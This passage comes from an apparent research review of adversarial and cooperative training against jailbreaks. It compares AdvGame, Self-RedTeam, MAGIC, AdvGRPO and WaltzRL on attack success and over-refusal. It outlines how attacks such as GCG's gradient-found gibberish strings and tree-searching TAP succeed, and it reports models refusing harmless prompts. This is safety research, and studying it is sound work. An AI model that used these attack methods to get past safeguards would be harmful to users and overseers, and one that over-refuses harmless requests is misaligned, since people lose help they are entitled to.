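| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
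| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

On Qwen, AdvGame reduced attack success far more than Self-RedTeam did, but the resulting model answered slightly fewer harmless prompts. The model retained its general ability. On Arena-Hard, where an automated judge compares answers to difficult questions, it scored 61.3, compared with 55.5 for the original model and 52.2 for Self-RedTeam.

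AdvGame's Llama model answered 69.9% of the WildJailbreak prompts that are structured like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful, down from 98.8% for the original model. It did better than the original on XSTest, which uses ordinary questions containing alarming words.

Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to a weak Llama attacker. They think it produced too few harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so the defender never learned to answer them. In support, they note that their Llama version of Self-RedTeam showed a similar drop, to 72.8%. But Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own Llama model on this kind of prompt, so the drop is not inevitable with a Llama attacker. Some of it may come from how Paulus and colleagues trained their models.

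They also ran attacks that adapt to each finished model. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several lines of attack at once. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters, often unreadable, that makes it comply. The last column uses AdvGame's own trained attacker, which had ten attempts at each request. The table gives attack success on HarmBench:

| Model and training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame attacker |
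|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame was much more robust than Self-RedTeam to readable attacks, but it did no better against GCG, whose success rate on Qwen was slightly lower against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker is penalized for moving away from the reference model, which keeps its attacks close to ordinary language, so the defender doesn't train on strings like GCG's. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a filter for improbable text could catch them.

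### Did the separate rewards cause the improvement?

The comparison with Self-RedTeam doesn't answer this, because AdvGame also uses two models instead of one, a different judge, a different training method and running averages of the weights. It may also have used far more computation. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs (768 GPU-hours), while Liu and colleagues used four GPUs of the same type for two to four hours (8 to 16 GPU-hours).

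The closest match to Self-RedTeam is a version of AdvGame that scores each response separately and trains with GRPO. It keeps the swapped rewards and separate models. The table compares it with other variants, all on Qwen:

| Variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
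| DPO, attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| DPO, each response scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO, no running averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

On HarmBench, the gap between Self-RedTeam and AdvGame is 12.1 points, but it falls to 1.9 when Self-RedTeam is compared with the GRPO version of AdvGame instead. On WildJailbreak, the same change reduces the gap from 32.6 points to 18.8. Swapped rewards and separate models may therefore matter more on WildJailbreak, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

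AdvGame's results depend heavily on parts of the method other than the swapped rewards. A variant that kept the swapped rewards but dropped the running averages did worse than Self-RedTeam on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Scoring each response separately removed most of AdvGame's advantage on HarmBench.

The attacker's reward can help the defender only by changing what the attacker learns. The fourth variant is therefore especially informative, because its attacker learned to follow the required format but not to jailbreak the defender. Attack success rose by only 0.4 points on HarmBench, but by 8.1 on WildJailbreak and 4.7 on DAN, so training the attacker to jailbreak does seem to help the defender against some kinds of prompts. An inverted reward might still be worse than no attacker training, if it did lead the attacker to provoke gibberish.

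Nobody has tested that directly. AdvGame's appendix examines the size of the judge, the attacker's use of reasoning and other choices, but none of its experiments inverts only the attacker's reward. Such an experiment would also need several runs per variant. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated AdvGRPO's training three times, attack success on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points with the full method and up to 16.9 points with parts of it removed. AdvGame reports a single figure for each variant, so even an eight-point difference could be partly due to chance.

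MAGIC and AdvGRPO provide indirect evidence that opposed rewards can work. MAGIC, which uses a nearly zero-sum game and separate models for the attacker and defender, greatly outperformed Self-RedTeam in its main tests. AdvGRPO gives the attacker and defender opposite rewards for each response to a harmful request, but credits the attacker only for on-topic responses. Changing what the shared score measures can therefore remove the attacker's incentive to provoke gibberish. However, under this score the defender still earns the full reward for answering a harmful request with gibberish.

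AdvGRPO and AdvGame both reach 4.7% on HarmBench, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the original Qwen model scored differently in the two evaluations. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 18.8% for it before AdvGRPO training, while Paulus and colleagues measured 31.6% before AdvGame training, so AdvGame achieved the larger reduction. AdvGRPO also appears better at answering harmless XSTest prompts, at 95.6% with the 7-billion-parameter attacker compared with AdvGame's 81.2%. However, the original model scored 95.6% in the AdvGRPO evaluation and 82.4% in the AdvGame evaluation, so neither method changed the score much.

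Continued attacker training mainly reduced attack success in AdvGame, but in MAGIC it mainly helped the defender avoid over-refusal. When Wen and colleagues froze MAGIC's attacker after its initial training, attack success on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, lower than the 19.8% with the full method. But the defender also refused more harmless prompts, answering only 81.2% of those in XSTest, compared with 94.5% with the full method.

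Separate rewards are still a sensible choice when giving the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward would reward it for outcomes that no attacker would want. But the published results do not show how much of AdvGame's improvement comes from using separate rewards.

### A second model that cooperates

The second model can help the first instead of attacking it. In WaltzRL, the method introduced in *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the second model reviews the first model's answers and suggests improvements. The two models are still used together after training, and the reviewer steps in when it classifies an answer as unsafe or as an unnecessary refusal.

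The answering model earns a reward $R_c$ of 1 if its response is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The reviewer's main reward is the improvement that its feedback produces,

$$R^{\mathrm{DIR}} = R_c(\text{revised response}) - R_c(\text{current response}).$$

The reviewer earns 1 if its feedback turns an unsafe answer into a good one and −1 if it spoils a good answer. Both models can gain at once, so the game is non-zero-sum in the opposite direction from a contest. The reviewer's full reward is

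$$R_f = \alpha R^{\mathrm{DIR}}R^{\mathrm{label}} + \lambda R^{\mathrm{label}} + \gamma R^{\mathrm{format}},$$

where $R^{\mathrm{label}}$ is 1 if the reviewer correctly diagnoses the current response and 0 otherwise, $R^{\mathrm{format}}$ rewards output that a program can read, and the Greek letters are weights. Multiplying the first two rewards means that the reviewer gets no credit for an improvement that follows a wrong diagnosis. Without this condition, the improvement reward dominated and the diagnoses got worse during training. Accurate diagnoses matter because they decide whether the first model has to revise its answer.

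WaltzRL reduced unsafe responses on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6%. It also reduced over-refusals from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. An ordinary safety filter cannot reduce over-refusals, because it can only turn answers into refusals. When Zhang and colleagues tested existing filters, unsafe responses fell but over-refusals rose.

Some of the benefit comes from simply having a reviewer, since two untrained models that followed the same procedure already produced fewer unsafe answers and over-refusals. But the untrained reviewer intervened too often. Training made it intervene less often and reduced both kinds of error further. The content of the feedback also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reviewer with standard sentences based on the correct diagnosis, the results were worse than WaltzRL's. Detailed explanations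 were especially important for getting the first model to withdraw an unnecessary refusal.

These results do not show that cooperation can replace an attacker. WaltzRL draws its prompts from a fixed dataset, so no attacker adapts to the two models during training. Its scores also measure two models working together, while AdvGame's measure a single model that needs no reviewer after deployment. An attacker like AdvGame's could write WaltzRL's training prompts, combining the two approaches.
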